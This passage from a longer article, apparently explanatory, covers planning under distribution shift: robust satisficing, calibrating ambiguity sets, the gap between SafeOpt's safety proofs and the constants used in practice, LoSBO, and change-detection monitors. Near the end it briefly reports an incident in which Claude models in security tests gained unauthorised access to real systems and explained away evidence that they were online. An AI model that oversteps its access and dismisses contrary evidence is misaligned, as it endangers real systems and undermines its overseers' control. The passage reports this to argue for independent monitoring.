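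Another method, *robust satisficing*, doesn't require a radius. The planner sets an acceptable average loss and picks the action whose loss rises above that level as slowly as possible as the distribution moves away from the data. A confidence set works better when the planner knows how far the distribution will move but not in which direction. Robust satisficing can do better if the planner knows the direction but greatly underestimates the distance. Li and colleagues found this in a stock-planning problem with rising demand, where planners could order early or pay for emergency deliveries later. Robust satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and reversed when the planner overestimated the rise.

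### How large should the set be?

Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without information about the shift beyond the original sample. That sample is equally compatible with a future mean of 1, 1.2 or 5. Choosing the size of the set therefore requires information beyond that sample.

*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives each numerical feature a weight of −log(1 − ρ)/u, where ρ is the probability that the feature moves by no more than a distance u in deployment. Experts or historical data supply both numbers. For the same ρ, a feature with a tenth of the distance gets ten times the weight, so it can move much less in the worst-case distribution.

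Another option is to choose the size of the ambiguity set by testing different sizes on data. An experiment in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) increases the radius until the worst-case cost is at least as high as the observed average cost in enough batches of data. The maximum radius doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the method can compensate for a model that stays wrong, but it can't account for changes after the last batch.

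The plant's operators could also look at how much the mean has changed from year to year. Suppose they have ten past changes and the next one resembles them, so that it is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven. It then has a 1/11 chance, or 9%, of being the largest. The operators have only ten data points for this purpose, even if they measured thousands of units each year. Under the same assumption, they would need 19 past changes to be 95% confident that the next one won't be the largest.

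### Convenient constants in safe Bayesian optimisation

A guarantee can also lapse because people leave out the part that is hard to calculate. SafeOpt, which explores outward from a known safe setting, uses a model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each setting x. It assumes that the true value lies in the range

μ(x) ± β × σ(x)

The safety proof requires β to be large enough that, with high probability, the range contains the true value at every setting in every round. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, as far as they know, every implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, so the safety guarantee no longer applies.

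The theoretical β is the sum of a term for measurement noise and an upper bound on the unknown function's *norm*, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is. Engineers have no practical way to derive that bound from what they know about a machine. Some older formulas for β are also so conservative that they can prevent any exploration.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. They ran each version 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements per run. Performance is the value of the best setting found, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

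| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

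The averages make the shortcuts look better than they are. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average failure rate is below the 1% that the algorithm was set to allow. But the guarantee should hold for every function, and someone who tunes a single machine may be dealing with the worst function.

The correct bound prevented violations, but in 30% of runs the algorithm couldn't certify any new setting, so it never started. With β = 2, engineers instead get an algorithm that usually works. Fiedler and colleagues accept a few failures when a robot's crash only spoils an experiment. They object to using β = 2 when a failure would destroy the machine or harm a patient, because nobody can then tune β by trial and error.

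A wrong model can cause violations even when the norm bound is correct. When the model was built for a function that varied four times more slowly across settings than the real one, roughly a tenth of runs were unsafe.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues propose two main repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt uses a newer formula for β that is less cautious and easy to compute, but it still needs the norm bound. LoSBO, the last row of the table, takes the model out of the safety check. It needs only a limit L on how fast the function can change and a limit E on the measurement error. For a limit on cost, a new setting is safe if

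measured cost + E + L × (distance to the new setting) ≤ limit

On the earlier dial, the limit is 10 and the cost changes by at most 1 per step. If a setting reads 8.5 and the reading could be off by 0.3, its true cost is at most 8.8, so every setting within 1.2 steps is safe. The constant β now affects only which safe setting the algorithm tries next, so a bad choice of β can slow learning but can't cause a violation.

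LoSBO's results in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters calculated L from the true function and added 10%. A real user would have to get L from physics or a simulator. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO also has no proof that it will explore everything it safely can.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary of this work, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a norm bound. Data alone can't supply the bound, because the function could always have a narrow spike between two measured points. The smoothest curve through the measurements therefore gives only a lower limit on the norm.

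Later work replaces the norm bound with other assumptions. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that fit the measurements and use a value near the top of their norms as the estimate. Users no longer have to guess the norm, but the safety proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the simulated functions.

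Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) do not use the norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. They draw whole functions from a model the user chooses and use the band containing all of them as the error range. The scenario approach then gives the probability that the band contains the true function, provided the user's model is right. They used this method to tune a real pendulum's controller over 20 rounds without a violation. This is weak evidence of safety, because 20 independent experiments would all succeed more than a third of the time even if each had a 5% chance of failure.

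*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) extrapolates a function's RKHS norm from how the fitted curve's norm grows as measurements get denser. The method has a rigorous basis for sufficiently smooth functions, but it needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to test. It is therefore suitable for approximating a function that a computer can evaluate, but not for exploring a dangerous machine.

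*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) finds that most applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. It also notes that LoSBO's slope limit isn't easy to determine either.

### Noticing the change in time

A wrong belief about deployment does less harm if the decision-maker corrects it when contrary evidence arrives. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude language models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judges that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they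 were on the real internet. Ordinary estimation error shrinks as new data arrive, and a wider margin can protect people in the meantime, but new data can't correct a decision-maker who explains them away.

A monitor is therefore more useful if it doesn't depend on the decision-maker's view of the situation. Suppose the plant makes 98 units a month, and an automatic monitor compares each month's average emissions per unit with the old mean of 1. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds 1.156, which would happen by chance only once in 1,000 months.

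| Mean after the change (kg) | Excess per month (kg) | Average months until the alarm | Average total excess by then (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.9 | 56 | 160 |
| 1.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 58 |
| 1.2 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 47 | 1 | 47 |

The check quickly catches the shift to 1.2, which was too large for the margin based on 2,500 measurements. A shift to 1.05 does more total harm because it goes unnoticed for years. If the operators accept a false alarm every 100 months instead of every 1,000, they notice the smaller shift after 11 months on average. It therefore works well to combine a margin that covers small shifts with a monitor that catches large ones.

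False alarms can be expensive if each one stops production. Fiedler and colleagues note that noise alone can push a reading past the safety limit when a setting is safe but close to that limit, so they set LoSBO's error allowance to twice the noise bound. The algorithm then stays further from the safety limit and explores somewhat less.

A monitor that measures emissions can't prevent the first bad month. To act earlier, the operators have to watch something that changes before emissions do, for example by testing each delivery of raw material before using it. This would catch a supplier's change of recipe, but not a worn filter that lets more of the pollutant through. If the harm appears only years later, or nobody measures it, there may be no useful warning.

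Once the alarm goes off, the operators need a fallback that is safe under the new conditions. A plan of 80 units a month emits 96 kilograms if the mean has risen to 1.2, but 104 if it has risen to 1.3. The plant can always stop production, which is safe at any mean. An aircraft can't stop in mid-flight, so its fallback controller has to work even when the main controller's assumptions are wrong.
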